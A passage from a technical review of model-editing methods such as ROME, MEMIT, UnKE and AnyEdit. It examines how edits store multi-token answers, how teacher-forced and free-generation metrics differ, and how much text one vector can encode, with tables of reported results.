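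*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* identifies another way such information can appear. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at some positions will also run at positions where it doesn't help. The researchers studied this in a model trained on Othello moves, using board squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next.

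They measured how much different parts of the training signal helped the model represent these squares. The 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for the signal through shared weights and 0.6 to 3.1 for the signal from later predictions that used the state. A decoder that finds a later token in an ordinary state may therefore be reading a by-product of computation that is useful elsewhere. An edit's delta cannot pick up such by-products, because the weights stay frozen while the optimizer fits it. However, the original state to which MEMIT adds the delta can contain them.

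In the same paper, the researchers trained two-layer models on a task that requires one layer to mark a token so that the next layer can find it, even though the mark does not help the prediction at its own position. Myopic models could not learn the task. Ordinary training can thus produce intermediate states that serve later positions, and the relay route through "is" also requires such states.

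How far ahead this information extends depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) took the computation a model performs before producing any output, compressed it into a short code, and measured how much the code revealed about each future token. The code was informative mainly about the next few tokens when the text came from a formal grammar, but it remained fairly informative about much later tokens in a path-finding task.

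Most edited answers are only a few tokens long, so even the shorter range could cover them. But this measure is a statistical association and, as with *Future Lens*, does not show that the model's later predictions depend on the information.

### Writing out a whole name from one vector

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether one vector is enough to recover a complete name. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name in a news sentence and inserted it at the input of the same model. The only other input was a second vector, trained to make the model write out the name.

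The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The median name in the test set had three tokens. States from the middle layers worked best. Phi-2's accuracy rose from 64% to 93% when Morand and colleagues also gave it the original sentence, which it could copy from. The last token's state therefore often lacks part of the name, and the model can usually get the rest from the text.

How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens. A control experiment replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same text and used newly trained prompting vectors. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these sequences. Familiarity apparently lets the model recover a name almost as if it were a single word.

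This makes it more plausible that an edit's vector represents Donald Trump as a person and the model then spells out his name, which would not work for an invented name. But the 9% result is not an upper limit for edits, because it comes from states that the model computed normally, while ROME and MEMIT search for a vector that makes a particular answer likely.

The gap between 65% and 9% may arise because the vector represents familiar names better than random sequences, because the model completes them more easily, or both. The model writes one token at a time, so after the first token of a familiar name it can use its knowledge of that name to predict the rest. That knowledge is of little help with a random sequence.

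Morand and colleagues also averaged the input embeddings of a name's tokens, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The average contains no information about token order, yet Phi-2 still reproduced 51% of the names exactly. Only about one name in eight has a single token, at least under the tokenizer used for the Pythia models, so most of these successes required putting several tokens in the right order. The model must have inferred that order from its prior knowledge of names. It sometimes failed, as when it wrote "ITALY" as "YALIT".

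All these vectors come from text that already contains the name, but an edit has to insert its vector at the subject, before any of the answer has appeared. Morand and colleagues tested a closer case by training a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector. When they generated the country's name from the mapped vector, 74% of the results were exactly right.

This shows that the state at the end of a subject's name can contain enough information to recover the name of a related object. But many country names are probably single tokens, so the score is weak evidence about longer answers. The linear map is also a separate component trained on known pairs, so the model itself may not use the same information when it completes an ordinary sentence about the landmark.

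## Checking that the whole answer was stored

Wherever the later tokens come from, an edit has worked only if the model writes the whole answer. Researchers use five main measures to check this:

- First-token accuracy is the share of edits for which y1 is the model's top choice after the prompt.
- Average token accuracy is the fraction of target tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing.
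- All-token accuracy also uses teacher forcing, but an edit succeeds only if every target token is the top choice.
- Exact match compares the target with the text the model generates freely.
- The efficacy score, from ROME's tests on CounterFact, is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.

These measures can give very different results for the same edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing Watts Humphrey's employer from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Suppose each word is one token and the edit fails, so the model still begins with "Illinois". Free generation then produces the old answer, but the edit scores 75% under teacher forcing because the model correctly predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology" once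 it is given "Massachusetts".

An edit can also fail later in the answer, for example if the model begins with "Massachusetts" but continues with "General Hospital". The table compares the two failures, assuming that the old answer is still more probable than the new one in the first case but not in the second.

| Measure | "Illinois Institute of Technology" | "Massachusetts General Hospital" |
|---|---|---|
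| First-token accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Average token accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| All-token accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Efficacy score | Fail | Pass |

Only all-token accuracy and exact match reject both answers.

### Why easy later tokens raise the average

Suppose the model gets the first token right in a fraction a of edits, and each later token right in a fraction b when it has the correct tokens before it. The expected average token accuracy for an m-token answer is then

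(a + (m − 1)b) / m

If an edit has no effect on the first token but the model can always finish the name, a is 0 and b is 1. The score is then 50% for a two-token answer, 75% for four tokens and 90% for ten. Because the first tokens of an answer usually account for most of the loss, b can be high before any editing.

This head start can be large. In Jeong and colleagues' tests before any edit, Llama 3 had an average token accuracy of 26.0% on the new ZsRE answers but 0.9% on CounterFact, where nearly all answers are single tokens. Qwen2.5 scored 26.5% and 1.0%. Some of the ZsRE score may come from facts the models already knew, whereas CounterFact's answers are deliberately false.

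Liu and colleagues separated facts that unedited Llama 3 knew from those it didn't. They gave the model 2,000 ZsRE questions that researchers use to check whether edits disturb unrelated knowledge, and had another language model compare its responses with the reference answers. Llama 3 disagreed with the reference on 67% of the questions. On these, its all-token accuracy was 0.0%, but its average token accuracy was 37.6%, close to the 40.6% it scored on the questions where it agreed. Average token accuracy therefore barely distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not.

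All-token accuracy has the opposite problem, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the reference, such as "MIT" instead of the full name. It was therefore only 0.5% on the questions where Llama 3 agreed with the reference. This matters less on the prompt used for the edit, since the optimizer trains for the exact target tokens there, but it can matter a lot on paraphrases.

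For answers of m tokens, an average token accuracy of A means that all-token accuracy must be between 1 − m(1 − A) and A. The lower limit holds because every failed answer has at least one wrong token and so loses at least 1/m of its score. With an average of 96%, between 84% and 96% of four-token answers could be entirely right, or between 60% and 96% of ten-token answers.

### How the evaluation code handles several tokens

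The public ROME and MEMIT code uses different measures for the two datasets. For each target token in a ZsRE answer, it gives the model the prompt and the correct preceding tokens, then checks whether the model's top prediction is the target token. It averages the results, so the 99.8% that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports for ROME on ZsRE is an average token accuracy.

To check each prediction, the ZsRE code turns the target token into text, tokenizes that text again, and keeps only the first token. If the tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker, the code compares the model's prediction with that marker and counts correct predictions as wrong. Llama tokenizers add this marker, so the code needs a small change before it can evaluate Llama models.

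For CounterFact, the code appends the new and old answers to the prompt separately, averages the negative log-probability over each answer's tokens, and compares the two averages. MEMIT's version also records whether every answer token was the model's most probable next token.

Dividing by length can change the result when the answers have different lengths. Suppose Humphrey's old employer were "IBM", a single token with a probability of 0.40 after the edit. Suppose also that "Massachusetts" has a probability of 0.05 and the next three tokens have 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99.

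| | Probability of the whole answer | Total loss | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 0.047 | 3.07 | 0.77 |

The new answer has the lower average loss, so the edit passes, although the model is eight times as likely to begin with "IBM" as with "Massachusetts". The three easy tokens after the first bring the average down. The edit would fail if total losses were compared, but totals generally favour short answers. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison once as an average over tokens and once as a product of token probabilities. These two measures always agree when both answers have the same number of tokens, so the choice rarely matters on CounterFact.

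Even with one-token answers, the comparison is lenient, because a third answer may be more probable than both. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test on CounterFact questions, unedited Llama 3's answer differed from the reference answer on 49% of them. In 81.2% of those cases, the model still gave the reference a higher probability than the alternative.

### When teacher forcing and free generation agree

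If every target token is the model's top choice under teacher forcing, greedy generation from the same prompt produces the whole answer. Greedy generation always picks the most probable token, so it produces y1 first. Its input is then the prompt plus y1, the same input used for the second token under teacher forcing, so it produces y2, and so on up to ym.

Conversely, if greedy generation begins with y1 to ym, each of those tokens was the top choice given the correct tokens before it. All-token accuracy is therefore the same as exact match on the first m tokens of greedy generation.

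This requires the two runs to use the same prompt, including any special markers, and to split the answer into the same tokens. Rounding can also change the result when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The equivalence does not hold under random sampling. If each of the answer's four tokens has a probability of 0.6, greedy generation always produces the answer, but sampling produces it about 13% of the time.

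When a teacher-forced score is much higher than a greedy free-generation score, the main explanations are that the teacher-forced score included partial credit, the prompt changed, or the free-generation score also counted text after the answer.

### How much each change lowers the score

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for six editing methods on three models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly. Each edit started from the original model. For ROME, they used R-ROME, which fixes an inconsistency in how the original code uses key vectors.

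They evaluated each edit in two ways. In the usual evaluation, they gave the model only the question and measured average token accuracy. In the realistic evaluation, they added an instruction to answer the question, let the model generate freely until a stop token such as a period or line break, and had a language model judge the response. Across all methods and models, the average on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual evaluation to 38.9% in the realistic one. GRACE and WISE, which store edits outside the original weights, lowered this average. The table gives the results for three other methods on Llama 3, in percent.

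| Dataset | ROME, usual | ROME, realistic | MEMIT, usual | MEMIT, realistic | FT-M, usual | FT-M, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.2 | 80.3 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 100.0 | 91.6 |
| QAEdit | 98.7 | 69.1 | 96.7 | 64.9 | 100.0 | 56.0 |

Decoding seems to be only part of the explanation. Nearly all CounterFact answers are one token long, and teacher forcing has no effect on one-token answers. ROME and MEMIT still each lost about 12 points on CounterFact, so almost all of that loss must come from the other changes.

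Yang and colleagues then changed the settings one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3. The next table shows the effect of changing only the decoding. For every column, they cut the output to the target's length and scored the fraction of matching tokens.

| Method | Question only, teacher forcing | Question only, free generation | With instruction, teacher forcing | With instruction, free generation |
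|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 41.2 | 3.6 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 59.2 |

Free generation lowered ROME's score by 2 points and MEMIT's by 4 when the prompt was the question alone, and by 8 and 12 points when the prompt included the instruction. The instruction had already weakened the edits, so more answers contained an error that could spread to later tokens.

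These figures still include partial credit, because if the model writes "Illinois Institute of Technology", three of its four tokens also match the target in free generation. The next table starts from the free-generation scores above and adds the remaining two changes. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepts or rejects the whole answer.

| Setting | ROME, question only | ROME, with instruction | MEMIT, question only | MEMIT, with instruction |
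|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, cut to target length | 96.7 | 85.1 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| Judge, cut to target length | 95.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 70.4 |
| Judge, natural stopping | 47.8 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

The second row with the question alone is the best estimate here of how often the edited model wrote the whole answer. It is about 3 points below the usual score of 98.5% for ROME and about 8 points below the usual 96.5% for MEMIT, because teacher forcing and partial credit raise the usual scores.

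Letting the model stop naturally had a much larger effect. It lowered ROME's score by 48 points and MEMIT's by 43 without the instruction, and by 23 and 18 with it. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing and cutting the output to the target's length as the two main causes of inflated scores. For ROME and MEMIT, cutting the output mattered more with either prompt.

The edited models often wrote the right answer and then kept going. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is a problem for users, but it doesn't mean the edit failed to store the answer. ROME's loss includes no end marker, so the optimization doesn't train the model to stop. Adding a period or an end marker to the target might help, but it would make the target one token longer.

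The exact size of each step is uncertain. The final scores with the instruction, 55.6% and 52.9%, are 12 to 14 points below the realistic scores for the full QAEdit set, although the settings appear to be the same. Sampling error on 3,000 questions would account for only a point or two of that gap.

### Near-perfect all-token accuracy

Jeong and colleagues report much better results for KLOD, their fine-tuning method. On their 2,313 ZsRE edits with multi-token targets, average token accuracy was 99.85% for Llama 3 and 99.90% for Qwen2.5. All-token accuracy was 99.61% and 99.57%, so about 9 answers for Llama 3 and 10 for Qwen2.5 had any wrong token.

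Although they measured this under teacher forcing, greedy generation from the same prompts should begin with the whole answer just as often. The results are still compatible with the low scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, because a method can store almost every answer completely and still do badly when the evaluation includes the text that follows. In that paper, FT-M, which also fine-tunes one MLP layer, scored 100% in free generation when Yang and colleagues cut the output to the target's length, but only 20.2% when they let generation stop naturally.

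KLOD's all-token results cover only the prompts used for editing. For paraphrased ZsRE questions, Jeong and colleagues report average token accuracy instead: 86.9% for Llama 3 and 87.9% for Qwen2.5 over all 3,000 edits. All-token accuracy on the paraphrases is probably lower, since the average gives partial credit to answers with only some tokens correct.

KLOD was also tested on free generation, but only with 500 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, of which about seven would have multi-token targets if the sample was typical. A response counted as an exact match if the text before its first period or line break matched the target, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. KLOD's exact match rate was 99.6% on the edited prompts and 48.0% on paraphrases. A match required the model to end its sentence or line immediately after the answer, so edited models don't always run on past the answer.

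AlphaEdit, which optimizes a vector as MEMIT does, scored 66.6% on the same edited prompts, but its average token accuracy over the full set of 3,000 edits was 80.3%. The most likely explanation for this gap is that the model often added more text after a correct answer. Teacher forcing can't explain it because nearly all the targets are single tokens, and the gap is too large to be sampling error.

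KLOD's results are also weak evidence about how much one vector can hold, because KLOD, like LoRA, changes weights that act at every position. Its loss also trains on each target token until that token's probability reaches 0.85, and any answer that meets this threshold at every position passes the all-token test. ROME's stopping rule instead depends on an average over the tokens.

### A procedure for checking an edit

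The following checks need no special tools, and for short answers they take little computation compared with the edit itself.

1. **Log every token.** Append the target to the prompt, run the model with its edited weights, and record each target token's probability and whether it is the top choice. Testing the inserted vector instead could hide errors, because the edited weights may not reproduce it exactly. Run the unedited model on the same input to see which tokens it could already predict.

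2. **Generate freely.** Start from the same prompt and use greedy decoding for m tokens, then let the model continue for another 20 or so. If every target token was the top choice in the first step, the first m tokens should match the target. If they don't, the likely cause is a difference in the prompt or tokenization. Record separately whether the model wrote the answer and whether it stopped, repeated itself or contradicted the answer afterwards.

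3. **Change the prompt.** Repeat both steps with several paraphrases and with the instructions or chat format that users will see. Here the evaluator should also accept other correct wordings. On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME scored 42.2% on Llama 3 in Yang and colleagues' usual evaluation but 49.1% in their realistic one, probably because the judge accepted answers that came later in the sentence.

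4. **Report results by target length.** Give all-token accuracy and free-generation results separately for one, two, three and more tokens, with the number of edits in each group and the unedited model's scores. Small groups need caution. KLOD got all 40 multi-token CounterFact targets right on each model, but 40 successes out of 40 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. For answers of a sentence or more, exact match becomes too strict, and researchers often use measures of word overlap such as ROUGE.

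For a series of edits, the final check should come after the last edit, because later edits can damage earlier ones. After 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits, ROME scored 0.1% in the realistic evaluation on all three models that Yang and colleagues tested.

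## How long an answer one vector can carry

Most of the answers discussed so far are one to four tokens long, but the target of an edit can also be a paragraph or a worked solution. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits on EditEverything, a dataset of mathematics, code, chemistry, news and poetry with answers of up to 458 tokens. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much worse once the target was longer than about 30 tokens.

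They also used UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 questions with paragraph-length counterfactual answers. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100, which measure how much of the target's wording the model reproduces in the same order. Every method in the table computes one vector per answer.

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 42.8 |
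| MEMIT | 30.5 | 38.0 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 91.0 |

An unedited model scores about 24 because any fluent answer to the question shares some words with the target. On Llama 3, ROME therefore gained almost nothing over the unedited model, and MEMIT gained less than 7 points.

An example in *AnyEdit* shows how such an edit can fail. The target was a worked solution to a logarithm problem that contained a false step and ended with the answer 3/8. After a MEMIT edit, Qwen2.5 began with almost the same words as the target, then solved the problem differently and got 6, the correct answer. The unedited model would probably have written those opening words anyway. To succeed, the vector would have had to keep the model on a wrong derivation through the whole solution.

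### The "efficacy barrier"

Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to an "efficacy barrier" that affects any method that edits a single token's hidden state. Their Proposition 1 says that the efficacy of such edits has the upper bound

η = (1/N) Σᵢ sign( P[Yᵢ | Xᵢ] − max P[Y′ | Xᵢ] )

Xᵢ is a prompt and Yᵢ is its target, and the maximum is over every other output Y′. The model computes both probabilities with the optimized delta in place. Each term is 1 if the target is the most probable output and −1 if another output is more probable, so 90 successes in 100 edits would give η = 0.8.

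This formula restates the definition of a successful edit and averages the result over N edits. It has no term for the length of the answer, the dimension of the vector or the distance between the vector and the answer, so it implies no limit on answer length. It would also hold for a method that used ten vectors per answer.

The evidence for a barrier is therefore empirical. Jiang and colleagues tested 200 examples of each kind of knowledge and found that MEMIT did worse when the unedited model gave the target a low probability. They also cut texts to different lengths and found that longer targets were harder to edit. But a longer text almost always has a lower total probability, so the two findings overlap.

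They also added random noise to the prompt and found that it changed the probability of long targets less than that of short ones. This measures how much the model's text ordinarily depends on the prompt. An optimized vector could have a much larger effect than random noise, so the result doesn't show how many tokens such a vector could control.

### UnKE's single vector

UnKE, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the main evidence against a barrier at 30 tokens. Jiang and colleagues class it as single-token editing, yet it scores 93.3 in the same comparison in which MEMIT scores 30.5. According to their description, UnKE differs from MEMIT in two ways:

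- It puts the vector at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject.
- It uses gradient descent to update every parameter in one layer, including the attention weights, where MEMIT solves for changes to MLP matrices.

In the question "What is John Mayne's background and experience in journalism?", MEMIT would write its vector at the last token of "Mayne" and UnKE at the question mark. The model predicts the first answer token from the question mark's position, so UnKE's vector can affect that prediction without passing through attention. The question mark also comes after the whole question, so its hidden state can reflect what the question asks, while the state at "Mayne" is the same for every question that begins "What is John Mayne".

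Information from UnKE's vector still has to reach the later answer tokens through attention. One vector can apparently carry roughly a hundred tokens, since the target for the John Mayne question has 93 words. UnKE's new weights also act at the answer positions and might contribute there, but the method fits them to reproduce the vector and doesn't train them directly on the answer's tokens. Most of the information about the wording must therefore come through the vector.

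An edited model can have a high average score even when some of its answers are incomplete. On the John Mayne question, the UnKE-edited model followed the target for its first 13 words, wrote "several years" where the target had "over a decade", and then produced a different paragraph about the same journalist.

### How much information fits in a vector

The number of dimensions sets a theoretical limit. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, write it as

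L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

where L is the number of tokens, d is the vector's dimension, b is the number of bits per component, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so at 16 bits per component the limit is about 3,860 tokens. For GPT-2 XL, it is about 1,640. Both are far above 30.

Kuratov and colleagues then tested how much of this capacity a model can use. They placed one trainable vector before a text, froze the model, and optimized the vector until the model predicted the text under teacher forcing. The table gives the longest texts for which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The random texts consist of words drawn from a list of 100,000.

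| Model | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

How many tokens one vector can carry depends on the model as well as the vector's size. Pythia-2.8B reproduced only 128 tokens of book text from one vector, fewer than the smaller Pythia-1.4B. Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted about 1,090 more tokens of book text with the vector than without it, or 28% of the theoretical limit.

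The length limit depended on how hard the text was to predict. For each model, the vector could lower the total loss by a roughly constant amount, and the model could reconstruct any text whose total loss without the vector was below that amount. Kuratov and colleagues reported a reduction of about 4,870 bits for Llama-3.1-8B on book text and 4,540 bits on random words. This reduction equals the vector's contribution summed over all the tokens.

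By this measure, a name needs very little capacity, and a familiar name needs less than an invented one. An invented name whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 has a total loss of 23 bits, about half a percent of the vector's capacity for random words.

These numbers don't transfer directly to edits, because the vector has an easier job in the compression experiments.

| | Compressing a text | Editing with MEMIT |
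|---|---|---|
| Where the vector enters | At the input, before the first layer | At a middle layer, such as layer 8 of 28 in GPT-J |
| Position | Directly before the text | At the end of the subject's name, inside a prompt |
| What it has to do | Reproduce one text in one context | Work after several openings and leave other predictions alone |
| How the model receives it | As an input | From edited weights that only approximate it |

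The 99% threshold also allows 15 wrong tokens in a text of 1,568. In free generation, the first wrong token could change everything after it.

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the correct earlier tokens from the input. They trained two input vectors from which a frozen model produced hundreds of accurate tokens in a single forward pass. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes the input as one copy of the first vector, with copies of the second filling the remaining positions.

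None of the text is visible here, so the model cannot complete a phrase from its beginning. The result is therefore stronger evidence than teacher-forced compression that learned vectors can encode later tokens. But a copy of the second vector is present at every position, so the model doesn't have to retrieve all its information from one distant position, as it does after an edit.

### Optimization limits and distance

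Even if a vector could encode a long answer, the optimizer may not find that vector within its limits on steps and on the delta's length. AnyEdit uses 25 steps, as MEMIT does on GPT-J, but it allows a delta up to four times as long as the original vector, while MEMIT's limit on that model is 0.75 times. Jiang and colleagues say the methods they compared with AnyEdit kept their original settings, so the looser limit may explain part of AnyEdit's advantage.

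*AnyEdit*'s version of UnKE also uses 25 steps and a limit of four times the original length. If ordinary UnKE had the same settings, those settings were enough for one vector to carry most of a paragraph. *AnyEdit* does not include a direct test, which would give MEMIT more steps and a looser limit on 100-token targets while keeping a single vector.

Distance could also matter, because each new answer token moves the prediction further from the vector. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the norm of the last token's final hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to a small change at each earlier position. The response fell roughly exponentially with distance and was orders of magnitude weaker beyond a few tokens.

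Tian and colleagues explain this by how a change reaches the prediction. A change at the position where the model makes the prediction passes up through the layers almost intact, but a change at an earlier position has to pass through attention, which usually gives any one distant token a small weight.

However, they measured small changes to ordinary hidden states, while an edit makes a large change that can attract more attention. Holmov and colleagues argued that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed in this way. Kuratov and colleagues' vector still affected predictions more than 1,500 tokens later. Distance therefore probably makes a good vector harder to find, but does not impose a fixed limit of 30 or 100 tokens.

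### Losses when the vector is written into weights

A good vector is useful only if the edited weights can reproduce it. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that writing the vectors into the weights can lose many of the answers. Qwen2.5 produced 92.3% of the targets exactly in free generation after 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, but only 5.7% after 10,000 edits.

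MEMIT computes each value vector separately, so adding facts to the batch leaves the existing vectors unchanged but makes them harder to reproduce with the same weights. Answer length cannot explain the fall in edit success as batches grow, since nearly all CounterFact targets are one token long.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this interference by changing how MEMIT optimizes the vector. Their method, sparse target optimization, adds the penalty

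λ₁ ‖δ‖₁

to the loss. The L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the delta's components. This penalty pushes small components toward zero, while in their measurements the largest components kept almost exactly their original size.

The reason for doing this comes from the form of the weight change. An edit of a single fact a changes a matrix by Δa = ra vaᵀ, where ra is the difference between the new and old values and va depends only on the keys. For two edits a and b, the overlap between their weight changes is

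⟨Δa, Δb⟩ = (raᵀ rb)(vaᵀ vb)

If the residuals ra and rb have no nonzero components in common, the first factor is zero and the weight changes do not overlap. Sparse residuals are less likely to share nonzero components, but they still can.

On 2,000 CounterFact facts, the penalty cut the average size of raᵀrb from 541 to 251. The average loss with the vectors inserted rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0161. The next table shows how often, in percent, the edited models then produced the exact target in free generation.

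| Model and dataset | Edits | MEMIT | With the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 2,000 | 75.0 | 87.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 2,000 | 61.2 | 84.6 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 2,000 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 2,000 | 96.6 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 2,000 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 2,000 | 79.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 10,000 | 47.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 10,000 | 5.7 | 59.0 |

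For Qwen2.5 on CounterFact, the vectors became slightly worse at producing their targets but the edits became more accurate, so the improvement must come from the writing step.

GPT-J lost 7.5 points on ZsRE, where most answers have several tokens. This may be because the penalty removed components needed to produce the later tokens. But on Qwen2.5, tripling the penalty raised ZsRE accuracy from 88.9% to 99.1%, so this is not a general effect. Splitting the results by answer length would help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues do not do this.

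A stronger penalty can also weaken generalization. On GPT-2 XL, tripling the penalty reduced accuracy on paraphrased CounterFact prompts from 60.0% to 46.3%, although the model's other predictions changed less.

All these answers were short. The small increase in loss suggests that a short answer leaves much of the vector's capacity unused, while a paragraph would probably need more. Interference between facts also can't explain MEMIT's score of 30.5 on UnKEBench, because Jiang and colleagues edited one text into the model at a time.

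### One vector for each chunk

AnyEdit avoids relying on one vector for the whole text. It can use MEMIT, AlphaEdit or UnKE for the actual edit and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the target into chunks. Jiang and colleagues used 40 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen2.5, with no overlap. Cutting at sentence boundaries is also possible.
2. Choose a position for each vector. The first goes at the last token of the prompt, and each later one goes at the last token of the preceding chunk.
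3. Optimize the vectors in order. For each chunk, the input contains the prompt and the correct text of all earlier chunks, and gradient descent makes the next chunk more probable.
4. Record the key at each position and update the weights so that every key returns its own vector.

A 100-token answer therefore has three vectors on Llama 3, and none of them has to affect a token more than 40 positions away. The vector at the end of the prompt covers tokens 1 to 40, the one at token 40 covers tokens 41 to 80, and the one at token 80 covers tokens 81 to 100.

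When the edited model generates the answer, its MLP activation at token 40 should match the second key, which makes the edited weights produce the second vector. That activation depends on the preceding text, so a mistake in the first chunk could prevent a close match and weaken the rest of the edit.

Kuratov and colleagues' results support using more vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from a single input vector and 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

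Jiang and colleagues justify the order of the steps with the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information about the whole answer into one term for each chunk. The derivation does not set the chunk length. In their experiments, performance fell once chunks exceeded a certain size. Smaller chunks gave better edits but took more time. They recommend chunks of 40 tokens for most cases.

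The next table gives ROUGE-L scores and average editing times on UnKEBench, with one vector per answer and with AnyEdit's chunks.

| Base method | Llama 3, one vector | Llama 3, chunks | Qwen2.5, one vector | Qwen2.5, chunks | Seconds, one vector | Seconds, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 93.0 | 38.0 | 94.9 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 80.9 | 42.8 | 98.1 | 17.3 | 22.0 |
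| UnKE | 93.3 | 99.7 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 22.9 | 28.3 |

Across three datasets, AnyEdit took 24.7% longer on average. The increase is small for a method that runs several optimizations per answer, perhaps because short chunks reach the stopping threshold sooner.

For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the comparison changes both the number of vectors and their position, because AnyEdit starts at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the subject. UnKE already starts at the end of the prompt, and it gained only 6 points on Llama 3 and 8 on Qwen2.5, so position could account for much of MEMIT's 62-point gain on Llama 3. Running MEMIT with a single vector at the end of the prompt would separate the two effects.

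Length still matters when the position is right, since larger chunks gave worse results. MEMIT's scores with chunks also show that its usual weight update can store a paragraph, as long as each vector covers only a small part of it.

The edits work less well when the question is reworded. With MEMIT and chunks, Llama 3 scored 85.9 on paraphrased UnKEBench questions, according to the detailed results in *AnyEdit*. The paper's main table gives 95.6, apparently a copying error, because the detailed results list that number under a different measure. On paragraphs based on CounterFact, the score was 95.9 for the original questions and about 46 for paraphrases. The first key comes from the end of the question, so a reworded question may not match it.

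### Cutting the text at surprising tokens

A fixed window can cut a text in an awkward place, such as between "the product of" and "2 and 3" in one of Tian and colleagues' examples. AnyEdit++ uses the model's predictions to place the cuts. It runs the unedited model on the question and the target, then computes the surprisal of each answer token, which is the token's loss measured in bits.

For a text of L tokens, the method selects the L/40 tokens (rounded up) with the highest surprisal and starts a chunk at each one. If none of them is among the first three tokens of the text, the method replaces the least surprising selected token with the most surprising of those three. This produces about as many vectors as AnyEdit's 40-token chunks.

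Each vector now sits right before a token that is hard for the model to predict, where a change has the most direct effect. The easier tokens that follow depend less on the vector. But the rule sets no maximum chunk length, so if the surprising tokens are close together, one vector may have to cover a long stretch of text.

Tian and colleagues also argue that these cuts reduce interference within a text. When MEMIT writes all the chunk vectors together, the change that the weights produce at the key of chunk j is

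δj (kjᵀ A kj) + Σ δt (ktᵀ A kj), summed over t ≠ j

Here kj and δj are the key and delta for chunk j, and A is a matrix computed from the keys. The first term is the intended change. The sum contains unwanted contributions from the other chunks, and these are larger when the keys are similar. In the example Tian and colleagues plot, keys from surprise-based cuts were less similar than those from fixed windows. Across EditEverything, the chunks' texts were also less similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for fixed windows.

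The table compares average BLEU scores on EditEverything. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the target. Both chunking methods use MEMIT.

| Model | MEMIT, one vector | AnyEdit | AnyEdit++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.6 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5 | 81.8 | 85.3 |

Changing the cuts added 2 to 8 points, much less than AnyEdit's gain over MEMIT. The largest improvement was for code on Llama 2, from 50.8 to 70.5. AnyEdit++ was also ahead at every length on a set of 300 mathematical solutions, most of them longer than anything in EditEverything.

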